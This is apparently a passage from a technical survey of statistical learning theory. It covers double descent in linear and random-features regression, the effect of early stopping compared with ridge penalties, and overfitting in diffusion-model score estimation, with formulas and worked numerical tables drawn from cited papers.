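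The cost of g is easy to calculate when the inputs are Gaussian and the features are linear combinations of them. In that case g is independent of the features, so for p below n the ordinary regression formula holds with a larger noise variance. If U is the variance of g, then in large samples

excess risk = U + (σ² + U) · p/(n − p).

The model cannot predict g on new data, and it fits g on the training data as if it were label noise. Both effects add to the test error, and the error from the second grows without bound as p approaches n, even when σ² is zero.

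### Random projections

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections* (Bach, 2024) covers this case for any covariance Σ of the d input variables. The p features are Sᵀx, where S is a d × p matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1, and training finds the minimum-norm output weights. The prediction problem stays the same as p grows, whereas in the equal-variance formulas it changed with p/n.

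His result is simplest in terms of the learnabilities L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ). Let U(k) = Σ(1 − L_i)s_i, where s_i is the target's variance along direction i and κ is set so that the learnabilities add up to k. Then U(p) is the variance that p random projections leave unexpressed. For p below n, the excess risk is the expression above with U = U(p). For p and d above n, it is

excess risk = E_∞ + (σ² + U(n)) · n/(p − n),

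where E_∞ is the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator on the raw inputs.

The error identity explains the second term when S is Gaussian. Let P be the projection onto the span of the training inputs. The labels fully determine the part of the fitted weights inside this span, which is X⁺y for every draw of S. The part outside the span depends on (I − P)S, which is independent of everything that training uses. It adds a random vector with mean zero to the weights, and the expected cost is

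|X⁺y|² · trace((I − P)Σ)/(p − n − 1).

Starting gradient descent on the raw inputs from random weights of variance ν² adds ν² · trace((I − P)Σ) to the expected test loss. The finite layer therefore adds as much as random starting weights with ν² = |X⁺y|²/(p − n − 1), which shrinks as the layer widens.

The table applies Bach's formulas to the earlier example with five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.001. There are 100 training examples, the target has variance 1 along one strong direction, and σ² is 0.1.

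| Features p | Loss from the target | Loss from label noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.94 |
| 110 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.95 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| Infinite | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Below the threshold, the excess risk is lowest at about 40 features. Near 100 features the model does worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 1. The loss from the target peaks there too, although the target is an exact linear function of the inputs. Beyond the threshold both losses fall towards their values at infinite width, where only the number of examples limits the model's performance.

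As the number of examples goes to infinity at fixed p, the noise term vanishes and the excess risk tends to U(p). With 1,000 features, this limit is about 0.009, but the excess risk does not decrease steadily toward it. It is 0.036 with 100 examples, rises to about 1 with 900 because 900 is close to the threshold, and falls to 0.021 with 10,000.

### Equal variances and three transitions

If the inputs all have variance 1, the sums disappear. Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, derive the loss for this case with a method from statistical physics. The formula depends on which of d, p and n is smallest. For a linear target, the excess risk is as follows.

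| Smallest number | From the target | From label noise |
|---|---|---|
| d (inputs) | 0 | σ² d/(n − d) |
| p (features) | \|θ*\|² (1 − p/d) · n/(n − p) | σ² p/(n − p) |
| n (examples) | \|θ*\|² (1 − n/d) · p/(p − n) | σ² [n/(d − n) + n/(p − n)] |

As p goes to infinity, the formula in the last row becomes the earlier one for equal variances, with d as the number of features. As n goes to infinity, the formula in the middle row becomes |θ*|²(1 − p/d), the part of the target that p random combinations of the d inputs cannot represent.

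Three boundaries separate the rows. When d is above n, the loss diverges at p = n, with or without label noise. When p is above n, the loss diverges at d = n if the labels are noisy, and adding features does not help because linear features span at most d dimensions. When d and p are equal and both below n, the loss stays finite. At this boundary the features become able to express the whole target, so the loss from the part they could not express drops to zero.

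Rocks and Mehta trace both divergences to very small nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix that the fit inverts. They also report that the boundary at d = n disappears with a nonlinear activation, because the nonlinearity keeps the small eigenvalues away from zero. A nonlinear part of the target adds its variance to σ² in the noise column and, separately, once to the excess risk, since linear features never predict that part.

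### Nonlinear features

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, prove the corresponding result for nonlinear features such as ReLUs. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, so that each coordinate has variance 1, and the first-layer weight vectors are uniform on a sphere too. The numbers n, p and d go to infinity in fixed proportions. The target is a linear function of variance F₁² plus a random nonlinear function of variance F₂². The excess risk tends to

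F₁² · B + (σ² + F₂²) · V + F₂²,

where B and V depend only on p/d, n/d, the penalty and the activation.

F₂² enters the test error exactly as the unexpressed part of the target did above. A model with p and n proportional to d learns none of the target's nonlinear part and fits it as if it were label noise. Mei and Montanari tested this with n = 300 and d = 100 on three targets: a linear function with noise of variance 0.5, and two noise-free functions whose quadratic parts had variance 0.5. The three curves of test error against width nearly coincided.

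The expressions for B and V are long, but without a penalty they simplify to the same pattern as for random projections. When p > n, B is its infinite-width value plus a constant times n/(p − n), and V is its infinite-width value plus n/(p − n). The next table gives their values for ReLU features, a linear target and n = 3d. Excess risk is in units of F₁², so the zero predictor has an excess risk of 1.

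| Features p | No label noise | σ² = F₁²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| n/5 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| n/2 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| 0.9n | 1.63 | 6.13 |
| 1.1n | 1.48 | 6.64 |
| 2n | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10n | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Infinite | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The labels have no noise and the target is linear, so the peak in the middle column comes entirely from the random features. Mei and Montanari prove that B and V are both infinite at p = n and strictly decrease beyond it. In the linear model with equal variances, the loss of signal instead rises with p/n above the threshold, because each new feature there is also a new input.

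An infinitely wide model can do worse than a model with no features, which predicts zero, fits no noise and has an excess risk of F₁². With ReLU features and n = 3d, the infinitely wide ridgeless model has lower test loss than every narrower one as long as σ² + F₂² is below about 3F₁². Above that threshold, predicting zero is better than using any number of features.

Mei and Montanari find that the best penalty for a very wide model depends on whether the signal-to-noise ratio F₁²/(σ² + F₂²) exceeds a critical value. Above that value, the best penalty is vanishingly small, and below it a positive penalty lowers the loss. Their expression for the critical value simplifies to the variance of the activation's linear part divided by the variance of its nonlinear part. For a ReLU these variances are 0.25 and about 0.09, so the critical value is about 2.75.

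The nonlinear part of the activation acts as a ridge penalty, much as the many weak directions do in linear regression. In high dimension, the nonlinear parts of two different inputs' features are nearly uncorrelated, so they add little to the kernel except a constant on its diagonal. For a linear target, the best penalty is smaller when the signal is stronger relative to the noise. Once the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 2.75, a ReLU's built-in penalty is already larger than the best one, and any added penalty increases the test loss. Fitting the noisy labels almost exactly is then the best choice among ridge models of that width, though its excess risk can still be well above zero.

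Mei and Montanari let the penalty go to zero only after n, p and d have gone to infinity. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this limit gives the loss of the minimum-norm interpolator. Their simulations with a penalty of 10⁻⁸ agree closely with the formula.

### Which randomness causes the peak

The fitted model depends on three random draws: the first-layer weights, the training inputs and the label noise. How much of the peak in test loss is attributed to each depends on how the variance is decomposed.

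Mei and Montanari average only over the label noise and count everything else as bias, so their bias term diverges at p = n. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) split that bias further. They average over the noise first, then the first-layer weights, then the inputs, and record how much variance each step removes. Without a penalty, the contributions of the label noise and the first-layer weights diverge at the threshold. The contribution of the inputs and the remaining bias stay finite and are constant for all p above n, so the fall in test loss beyond the threshold comes only from the noise and weight contributions. Their calculation uses the non-rigorous replica method but matches simulations with 200 input dimensions.

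Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, point out that the first-layer weights or the training data can appear responsible for the peak, depending on which is averaged over first. They use a decomposition that does not depend on the order. For each set of random draws, they compute the variance that the draws explain together and subtract what the smaller sets inside it already explain. For random features in the proportional limit, exactly two terms diverge at p = n: the interaction between the first-layer weights and the inputs, and the interaction of both with the label noise. The bias never increases with width.

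The peak in test loss comes from the random features and the training inputs together. It occurs when the inputs drawn barely determine the weights on the features drawn.

Averaging over either draw removes the divergence. In practice, one can train K models with separate first layers on the same data and average their predictions, which shrinks the term with n/(p − n) by a factor of K. In the example with five strong directions, one model with 110 features has an excess risk of 1.95, and the average of ten such models has about 0.21. A single model with 1,100 features does better, at 0.034, but adding features is not always better than averaging. With 100 examples, doubling a model from 50 to 100 features puts it exactly on the peak, while averaging two models of 50 features does not. d'Ascoli and colleagues also find a region in their curves where averaging beats doubling.

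Adlam and Pennington also consider averaging over training sets, which they find more efficient than averaging over first layers when the model is wide. But they give each model its own independent training set, and someone with that much data could also pool it.

### One formula for width, sample size and spectrum

The proportional limit ties n, p and d together, and in practice nobody can say which proportions a given data set belongs to. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, remove d from the formula. They start from the eigenvalues λ_i of the infinitely wide kernel, of which there may be infinitely many, and ask what happens with n examples, p features and a ridge penalty δ. The effective penalty κ solves

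1 + n/p − √((1 − n/p)² + 4δ/(pκ)) = (2/p) · Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

The loss then follows in closed form from κ, the λ_i, the target and the noise. They prove that the true excess risk differs from this value by a relative error of about 1/√n + 1/√p, up to logarithms, when the spectrum is regular and the penalty is not too small. The result confirms a formula that Simon and colleagues conjectured in 2023.

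With δ = 0, the square root becomes |1 − n/p|, and the learnabilities add up to the smaller of n and p. The number of features and the number of examples limit the model in the same way, and the smaller one determines how far down the spectrum it can learn. The rest of the formula reduces to Bach's two expressions, with the kernel's spectrum in place of the covariance of the inputs. With p = n, the loss grows like 1/√δ as a small positive penalty shrinks.

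For a power law, λ_i = i^(−α), the formula shows how width adds to the harm that an infinitely wide kernel already suffers. Suppose that p = cn with c above 1, and let n grow. The unexpressed part of the target vanishes, and the excess risk tends to

σ² · [(α − 1) + 1/(c − 1)].

The first term is the tempered limit for kernels, and the second is the error added by finite width. For α = 2, their sum is 2σ² with twice as many features as examples and 1.1σ² with eleven times as many. For α = 1.1, the same widths give 1.1σ² and 0.2σ², so most of the error at the smaller width comes from having too few features. The first term remains at every width, so interpolation is never benign.

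When p is much smaller than n, noise adds only about σ²p/n to the excess risk. If the target is smooth enough to have a finite norm in the kernel's function space, the error from the part of it that the features cannot express shrinks like p^(−α). For α = 2, these two errors balance when p grows like n^(1/3), and the excess risk then falls like n^(−2/3) without any penalty. Such a model does not interpolate, and its small size limits overfitting as a penalty would. A tuned penalty improves on this rate only for still smoother targets, where the rate can reach n^(−4/5).

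Defilippis and colleagues give these rates for every combination of width and penalty. When p is at least of order n and the penalty shrinks fast enough, they find a plateau where the excess risk stays constant as n grows. Their proof requires a positive penalty and extends only slightly into this plateau, so the limit above for δ = 0 follows from the formula but not from their theorem. Bach's result covers a zero penalty, but it assumes the eigenvalues lie in a bounded range away from zero, which rules out power laws. His simulations with power-law spectra nevertheless match his formulas.

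### What the limits leave out

Mei and Montanari's theorem assumes inputs that look the same in every direction, which excludes the high-variance directions that mattered so much in the linear case. Defilippis and colleagues allow any spectrum, but they assume that certain sums of squared features stay close to their averages. Many nonlinear features violate this assumption, and even inputs spread uniformly on a sphere would require an extension of the proof. Their formula still matched simulations on a set of clothing images with 300 examples.

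The proportional limit, which fixes n/d and p/d, also cannot describe how nonlinear targets become learnable. For kernels in high dimension, the sample size caps the polynomial degree the model can learn. Mei and Montanari cite earlier work showing that the width imposes the same cap: if p lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), the model learns nothing above degree k, even from unlimited data. For 100 inputs, a model with a few hundred random features cannot learn quadratic structure, which acts as noise however much data there is. Learning it takes more than about 10,000 features and as many examples. As n and p grow past such thresholds, structure that had acted as noise becomes signal.

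All of these analyses also freeze the first layer. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks on image data and measured the test error after averaging 20 networks. When the weights barely moved during training, the error was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as the theory predicts. When the weights moved further, the error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width, likely because narrower networks learned better features, which a fixed random layer can't do.

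### The same layer in a diffusion model

Whether extra width helps also depends on what the model has to predict. A diffusion model generates images or other data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. This requires estimating the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, which the model learns through regression by predicting the added noise. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, July 2026) studies this regression problem with the model AWx, where W is a fixed random linear layer and A contains the trained output weights.

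They take Gaussian data with variance β in each of d directions, and add noise of variance s² at a fixed noise level. (They also shrink the data slightly, which is left out here.) In the proportional limit the population loss is U-shaped in the width p. Relative to a model that always outputs zero, and for d much larger than n, the loss for p above n is approximately

((min(p, d) − n)/d) · (β/s²)² + (1 − p/d),

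where the last term is zero once p exceeds d. If the added noise is weaker than the data, the loss rises with width from p = n until p = d and then stays flat. With d = 100n and β/s² = 10, a model with 2n features has about twice the loss of the zero model, one with 10n features about ten times, and one with d or more features about 99 times. There is no second descent.

The cause is the model's output in directions that the n training examples do not cover. Training adds noise to every example in all d directions, which determines the weights in every direction and makes the solution unique when p ≥ d. In an uncovered direction, the training inputs vary only through this noise, which has variance s². The model therefore multiplies the input there by −1/s², but the correct factor is −1/(β + s²). When s² is small, the output is far too large.

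Farghly and colleagues compare the diffusion model with ordinary regression on the same data, with the same two-layer architecture and noise-free linear labels. For p > d > n, the minimum-norm regression solution sets the weights to zero in directions the data don't cover. This adds no more error than predicting zero there, and adds little if the target hardly depends on those directions. In the diffusion model, there is only one solution, so the preference for minimum norm has no effect.

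The comparison makes regression look slightly better than it would if trained by gradient descent. Farghly and colleagues minimise the size of the product AW, which makes the width irrelevant once p exceeds d. Gradient descent on A alone would add the random weights outside the span that Bach's formula describes, and these would cause an extra loss that diverges near p = n. This extra loss shrinks as the width grows, but the diffusion model's error in uncovered directions remains.

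They also prove that, for any architecture with typical settings, the training loss and the population loss cannot both be small unless the sample size grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data. In practice, a single network handles many noise levels. Farghly and colleagues show that, in the linear model, sharing one set of weights across noise levels acts like a ridge penalty at the low ones. This keeps the population loss bounded as the noise level goes to zero, but raises the training loss.

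## How test loss moves as training error goes to zero

The losses so far are for fully trained models. Near the interpolation threshold, some of the models that gradient descent passes through during training have far lower test loss than the final one. Unless stated otherwise, all weights below start at zero.

### One direction at a time

It helps to write the sample size into the update, so that η no longer absorbs it:

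θ_(t+1) = θ_t + (η/n)Xᵀ(y − Xθ_t).

The eigenvalues s_i of the sample covariance XᵀX/n are the variances of the training examples along its eigenvectors. Take one eigenvector with sample variance s. The fully trained model has weight θ_i + z_i there, where θ_i is the true weight and z_i is fitted noise with mean zero and variance σ²/(ns). Each step closes a fraction ηs of the gap between the current weight and this end point, so after t steps the weight has covered a share

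f = 1 − (1 − ηs)^t ≈ 1 − e^(−ηts)

of the distance. About 1/(ηs) steps cover 63 per cent of it. Gradient descent therefore fits high-variance directions first and low-variance directions last.

Now suppose that the population covariance has the same eigenvectors, with variance λ along this one. The direction then adds, on average over the noise,

λ · [(1 − f)²θ_i² + f²σ²/(ns)]

to the excess risk. The first part is signal that the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise that it has already fitted. If every population variance is 1, any set of perpendicular directions will do, so the formula is exact.

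Take n = 100, σ² = 1, λ = 1 and a true weight of 1 in each of three directions.

| Sample variance s | Value of ηt when 63% fitted | Noise added when fully fitted | Value of ηt at lowest loss | Rise after the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 69 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The last row is plausible because, with 100 examples and 100 features of equal variance, the smallest sample variance along any direction is typically of order 1/n², or 0.0001.

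Adding the contributions of the three directions gives the loss over time. The training loss in the next table includes only these contributions.

| ηt | Training loss | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 1.84 |
| 70 | 0.015 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 2.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 41 |
| No limit | 0 | 101 |

By ηt = 70 the training loss is nearly zero and the excess risk is at its lowest. The remaining 0.015 of training loss is mostly noise in the weakest direction. Fitting it multiplies the excess risk by 67, but takes more than a hundred times as long as all the training up to that point. Someone who trained for a few thousand steps might never see the increase.

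### When the loss turns upward

Along a single direction, the loss falls until the share f reaches θ_i²/(θ_i² + σ²/(ns)), then rises. The minimum occurs at ηt = ln(1 + nsθ_i²/σ²)/s, which is never later than nθ_i²/σ². With the numbers above, that limit is 100 for every direction, however weak. The weakest direction reaches its lowest loss at ηt of about 100, with only 1 per cent of its weight fitted, and further training increases the loss along it.

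The rise in test loss is often too small to notice. In the strongest direction it is 0.0001, because 100 examples are enough to estimate a weight of 1 very accurately when the sample variance is 1. Without label noise, test loss does not rise in this aligned case.

Having many weak features also keeps test loss from rising much after the model has learned the strong directions. In the earlier example with five strong and 10,000 weak directions, fitting the noise in 100 labels through the weak ones adds only about 0.01σ² to the test loss. The weak features together give every remaining sample direction a variance of about 0.1, so training is essentially over by ηt = 50.

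Test loss can also start rising during training without any label noise if the sample and population directions differ. In the earlier example with a single training point, the features are (1, 1), the true weights are (2, 0) and the clean label is 2. Gradient descent keeps the two weights equal and raises both from 0 to 1. If the features have population variances 0.25 and 1, the excess risk starts at 1, falls to 0.8 when both weights are 0.4, and ends at 1.25. The model puts part of the signal on the second feature, which is unrelated to the label but varies a lot in new data.

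### Early stopping as a ridge penalty

Ridge regression adds a penalty μ|θ|² to the average squared training error. It fits a share s/(s + μ) of each direction, where s is the variance of the data in that direction, while gradient descent fits 1 − e^(−ηts). Both shares are small when the variance is low and near 1 when it is high, and they are similar if μ = 1/(ηt). With that choice of μ, ridge regression fits 50 per cent and gradient descent 63 per cent at s = μ. At s = μ/10, the shares are 9.1 and 9.5 per cent.

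Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, turn this resemblance into a bound for gradient descent with very small steps. With x = ηts, two inequalities hold for every x ≥ 0:

e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x) and 1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x).

By the first inequality, gradient descent misses no more of the signal in any direction than ridge regression with μ = 1/(ηt). By the second, it fits at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as much squared noise. Summing over directions shows that its total error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every stopping time.

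The bound holds for any features and any target when applied to the squared error in the weights or the prediction error at the training inputs. For the population loss, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average over random targets that favour no direction, and they say they do not know whether it holds for each fixed target. When the population variances are equal, the bound also holds for the population loss with any target.

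With the best stopping time for gradient descent and the best penalty for ridge regression, the average excess risk of gradient descent over such targets is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two methods' lowest errors in the weights differed by a factor of 1.004.

Gradient descent at time t exactly solves a ridge problem whose penalty is s/(e^(ηts) − 1) in a direction with sample variance s. The penalty is close to 1/(ηt) in low-variance directions and practically zero in high-variance ones. So early stopping protects against noise in low-variance directions much as ridge regression with a uniform penalty does, but it shrinks what the model has learned in high-variance directions less.

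No such formulas exist for losses other than the squared error. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a coarser result for any smooth convex loss. The stopped model's training loss plus a ridge penalty of 1/(4ηt) lies between the minimum of that sum over all weights and the minimum when the penalty is four times as large. This result covers only training loss and weight size, so bounding the test loss takes further assumptions about the data.

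### How a tuned penalty removes the peak

The peak at p = n comes from directions with tiny sample variances, and a ridge penalty limits what each of them can contribute. For Gaussian features of variance 1, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, show that the best penalty is μ = pσ²/(n|θ*|²). With this penalty the expected excess risk is the average of

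σ² · Σ 1/(ns_i + pσ²/|θ*|²),

where the sum runs over all p directions and s_i is zero outside the span of the examples. As s_i goes to zero, a term approaches |θ*|²/p, which is the loss from ignoring that direction altogether. Without a penalty it would grow without limit.

Adding an example to a data matrix never lowers any of its singular values, so it never raises any term of the sum in the formula. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the expected loss at the best penalty never increases with the sample size n, for any target and dimension. The same is true of any fixed penalty above the optimum, if it is added to the total squared error. A tuned penalty also keeps the expected loss from increasing with model size when the features are a random projection of equal-variance inputs.

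The next table returns to the example with p = 100, σ² = 1 and |θ*|² = 5, using large-sample formulas.

| Examples n | Excess risk without penalty | Excess risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | infinite | 1.8 |
| 110 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.74 |

Early stopping does nearly as well. With 90 examples, the matching stopping time is ηt = 4.5, where the bound of Ali and colleagues gives an excess risk of at most about 2.4.

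Features of unequal variance are harder to analyse. Nakkiran and colleagues simulated 30 Gaussian features, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1, and a target that depended almost entirely on the low-variance half. Without a penalty, the test loss peaked twice, near 15 examples and at 30. With the best penalty for each sample size, it fell steadily as the sample grew. They conjecture that this holds for every Gaussian covariance, and they prove it for a modified penalty that takes the covariance into account. For some non-Gaussian distributions, the loss can rise with more data even at the best penalty. In one two-feature problem, where the noise is large for one kind of example and absent for the other, the expected loss at the best penalty rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two.

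They also trained a model to classify images of clothing using 500 random ReLU features. A well-chosen penalty removed the peak in test error, both when they added examples and when they varied the number of features with the number of examples fixed at 500.

### Stopping against the best ridge penalty

In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to the population loss for essentially arbitrary targets. They assume that the labels are a linear function of the features plus noise, that the features meet the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, and that the signal's variance is at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance. Then for every ridge penalty of zero or more, there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The constant does not depend on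 n, the spectrum or the target, but it can exceed 1.69.

Their bound for gradient descent has the same form as the known bounds for ridge regression, with an effective penalty of

1/(ηt) + (total variance of the weak directions)/n.

Early stopping supplies the first term. The second is the built-in penalty that the weak directions create, which remains however long training runs.

Gradient descent can beat ridge regression by a factor that grows with n. Suppose that the variances are λ_i = i^(−α) and that the sum of λ_i^(1−2r)θ_i² is bounded, where a larger r means that the target favours high-variance directions more strongly. Gradient descent with a suitable stopping time then reaches an excess risk of order n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)), the best possible worst-case rate, for every r. Ridge regression matches this rate only up to r = 1. For α = 2, its worst-case rate is never faster than n^(−4/5),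 while gradient descent reaches n^(−8/9) at r = 2.

The reason is that ridge regression shrinks strong directions more than gradient descent does. In a direction whose sample variance is ten times 1/(ηt), ridge regression with the matching penalty misses 9 per cent of the signal, while gradient descent misses 0.005 per cent. To learn such a direction better, ridge regression must lower its penalty in every direction, which adds more noise from the weak ones.

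Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that unpenalized gradient descent, at any stopping time, has an average excess risk at least as high as the best ridge model's, and strictly higher except in degenerate cases. They infer that optimal stopping cannot be fully efficient.

The result holds because they average over random targets that favour no direction. The expected value of θ_i² is then the same in every direction, so the best share to fit in a direction of sample variance s is s/(s + μ*), with a single constant μ*. Ridge regression fits exactly this share, while the curve 1 − e^(−ηts) can match it at no more than one positive value of s. Stark and Steinberger note that their results fail if the target lies along the leading direction of the sample.

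The three directions from the start of the section show both cases. With a true weight of 1 in each, the best ridge penalty gives an excess risk of 1.500 and the best stopping time gives 1.501. If the target lies only along the direction with sample variance 1, the best ridge penalty gives 0.025 and the best stopping time gives 0.011.

So the two papers are compatible. A method can be slightly worse than ridge regression on one class of targets and much better on others, while never being more than a constant factor worse on any. The bound of Ali and colleagues limits the shortfall proved by Stark and Steinberger to 22 per cent under the same assumption about the target.

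Stark and Steinberger show that when gradient descent is run on a loss with a ridge penalty of at least μ*, and the step size is small enough, the average excess risk falls at every step towards that of the ridge solution. In each direction, the model's share rises towards s/(s + μ), which is never above the best share, so it cannot overshoot. Stopping early therefore only reduces accuracy. The remaining difficulty is estimating μ* from data, for which they give a procedure that takes less computation than cross-validation.

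### One pass through the data

The simplest form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses each example only once, so the sample size limits its training time and it can stop too early. When the i-th variance is i^(−2) and the target is rough, with r = 0.1, Wu and colleagues show that SGD's worst-case excess risk falls only as n^(−0.2), up to logarithmic factors, compared with n^(−0.29) for gradient descent.

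One-pass SGD can also beat gradient descent. Suppose one direction has variance n^(−0.9) and a true weight of n^(0.45), so the signal has variance 1. At least n² other directions share a total variance of about 1 equally, and the noise variance is at most 1. With so many weak directions, fitting the noise does almost no harm. But the weak directions also create a built-in penalty of about 1/n, and the strong direction's variance is only n^(0.1) times larger than that. Gradient descent therefore misses a share of about n^(−0.1) of the true weight, and its excess risk is at least of order n^(−0.2) at any stopping time, even with no label noise. The excess risk of one-pass SGD is of order (ln n)/n.

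SGD avoids this problem because it uses each example only once. When gradient descent reuses an example, it can reduce that example's error through the thousands of weak features, which leaves less error to fit with the strong feature. A new example's weak features are unrelated to those of earlier examples, so its error still reflects all the weight missing from the strong feature.

One-pass SGD's advantage is asymptotic. With a million examples, the fully trained model misses about a fifth of the strong weight, for an excess risk of about 0.04. One-pass SGD with the step sizes in the theorem misses 87 per cent, for an excess risk of at least 0.75, because its steps are too small for such a weak direction. By the same formulas, it overtakes gradient descent only at around 10³⁰ examples. The construction proves that gradient descent is not always better, but it gives no reason to prefer a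 single pass at any realistic sample size.

Wu and colleagues also show that the construction is impossible if the variances decay quickly and without sudden drops, as power laws and exponential sequences do. Suitably stopped gradient descent is then never more than a constant factor worse than SGD. Spectra that permit benign overfitting violate this condition, since both the violation and benign overfitting depend on a large total variance in the weak directions.

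*On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD* (Liu, Suykens and Cevher, 2021) bounds the error of random-feature models trained by one pass of SGD with averaged weights. As the number of features per example grows, the bound on the bias falls steadily, but the bound on the variance still rises to a single peak and then falls. With a constant step size, the excess risk shrinks at the same rate as for the minimum-norm interpolator.

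### Several descents in one run

Test loss can fall, rise and fall again during one run if gradient descent fits useful directions at different times. Suppose there are 100 examples with noise variance σ² = 1, and that sample and population variances agree. One direction has variance 10 and carries a signal of variance 1, fifty have variance 0.1 and carry no signal, and one has variance 0.0001 and carries another signal of variance 1. Fully fitting the noise in any one direction adds 0.01 to the test loss.

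| ηt | What the model has fitted | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 2 |
| 1 | The first signal | 1.01 |
| 100 | Noise in the fifty directions as well | 1.49 |
| 100,000 | Everything | 0.52 |

Stopping training at the first rise in validation loss gives twice the excess risk of training fully. The second descent takes a thousand times longer than the rise, and it happens only because the last direction learned has a strong signal relative to its noise.

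Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, calculate test loss throughout training for random-feature regression with a linear target in the proportional limit. Their derivation assumes that certain random quantities settle at their averages, and the results match simulations closely.

They find that the peak at p = n takes time to form. With three examples per input dimension, the test loss near this threshold first falls to a minimum at times between 1 and 10, where it is lower than the loss of the fully trained model. The peak develops afterwards, following the time course of the weakest directions in the first table.

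With a nearly linear activation, test loss can peak twice as the sample grows, once when the number of examples equals the input dimension and again when it equals the number of features. Bodin and Macris observe that the first peak appears earlier in training. This order is consistent with gradient descent taking longer to fit directions with smaller sample variance. Near the first peak, the nonlinear part of the features keeps the sample variances away from zero, so gradient descent fits those directions sooner than it does near the second peak, where nothing keeps the variances away from zero.

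When features far outnumber examples, the test loss falls during training in two steps separated by a long plateau, while the training loss settles after the first step. With twice as many features as examples, a small penalty and fairly large noise, the test loss rises into a long, low bump before falling again, which resembles the epoch-wise double descent others had observed in deep networks.

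Bodin and Macris drew the starting output weights at random for these curves, and the bump also appears when these weights are large. Some of the late fall in test loss may therefore come from training removing the effect of the starting weights, so the curves do not show how large a bump to expect when the weights start at zero.

### When less shrinkage is better

Early stopping and positive ridge penalties both shrink the fitted weights, but the weak directions already shrink them, sometimes too much. The best ridge penalty is then zero or negative. Hastie and colleagues, and Mei and Montanari, found cases where it is zero.

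In the example with five strong directions, with 100 training examples and a θ* of length 1 along one strong direction, the effective penalty λ⋆ is 0.104 and the interpolator misses 9 per cent of the true weight. By the standard approximation to the excess risk, a slight decrease in λ⋆ reduces the loss when σ² is below about 0.6 and increases it when σ² is above that. At σ² = 0.01, the interpolator's excess risk is 0.0099, and a ridge penalty of μ = −0.065 lowers this to about 0.0027. Stopping gradient descent at ηt = 2, before it has finished fitting the strong direction, raises the excess risk to roughly 0.04. Stopping much later does almost no harm, but its only benefit is to remove a little of the noise, because it cannot restore the missing 9 per cent.

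Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, explains why a negative penalty is only a partial remedy. A penalty of −ν multiplies the interpolator's weight in each sample direction by s/(s − ν), where s is the sample variance in that direction. This factor is above 1, so it corrects the shrinkage, but it is largest where s is smallest. In the example, ν = 0.065 raises the strong weights by about 6 per cent and multiplies the typical weak ones by nearly three. Cancelling the built-in penalty completely would need ν = 0.1, but the solution breaks down once ν reaches the smallest positive sample variance, about 0.081 here. Zhao proves that this gap between the required ν and the limit exists in general for a few equally strong directions above a flat background.

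Zhao's alternative is to run gradient descent with the negative penalty and stop it early. Each step then pushes the weights slightly outward as well as towards the labels, and the share fitted becomes

s/(s − ν) · (1 − e^(−(s − ν)ηt)).

This stays finite for any ν, and it exceeds 1 only for directions whose sample variance is above a threshold controlled by the stopping time. In the example, Zhao's recipe gives ν = 1.1 and ηt = 1. For typical sample variances of 1.1 and 0.1, the shares are 1.1 and 0.17. The model then recovers the full true weight in the strong direction (0.91 × 1.1 ≈ 1) and fits little of the noise in the weak ones. Under explicit conditions on the spectrum, Zhao proves that this beats every stable negative penalty by a factor that grows as a power of the problem's size. Choosing ν and the stopping time on held-out data keeps this advantage if the validation set is large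 enough.

The comparison by Wu and colleagues doesn't include these cases because it covers only penalties of zero or more. They conjecture that gradient descent can also match negative penalties with steps large enough that the weights overshoot and oscillate while the training loss still falls.

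## Harm from the starting weights when labels have no noise

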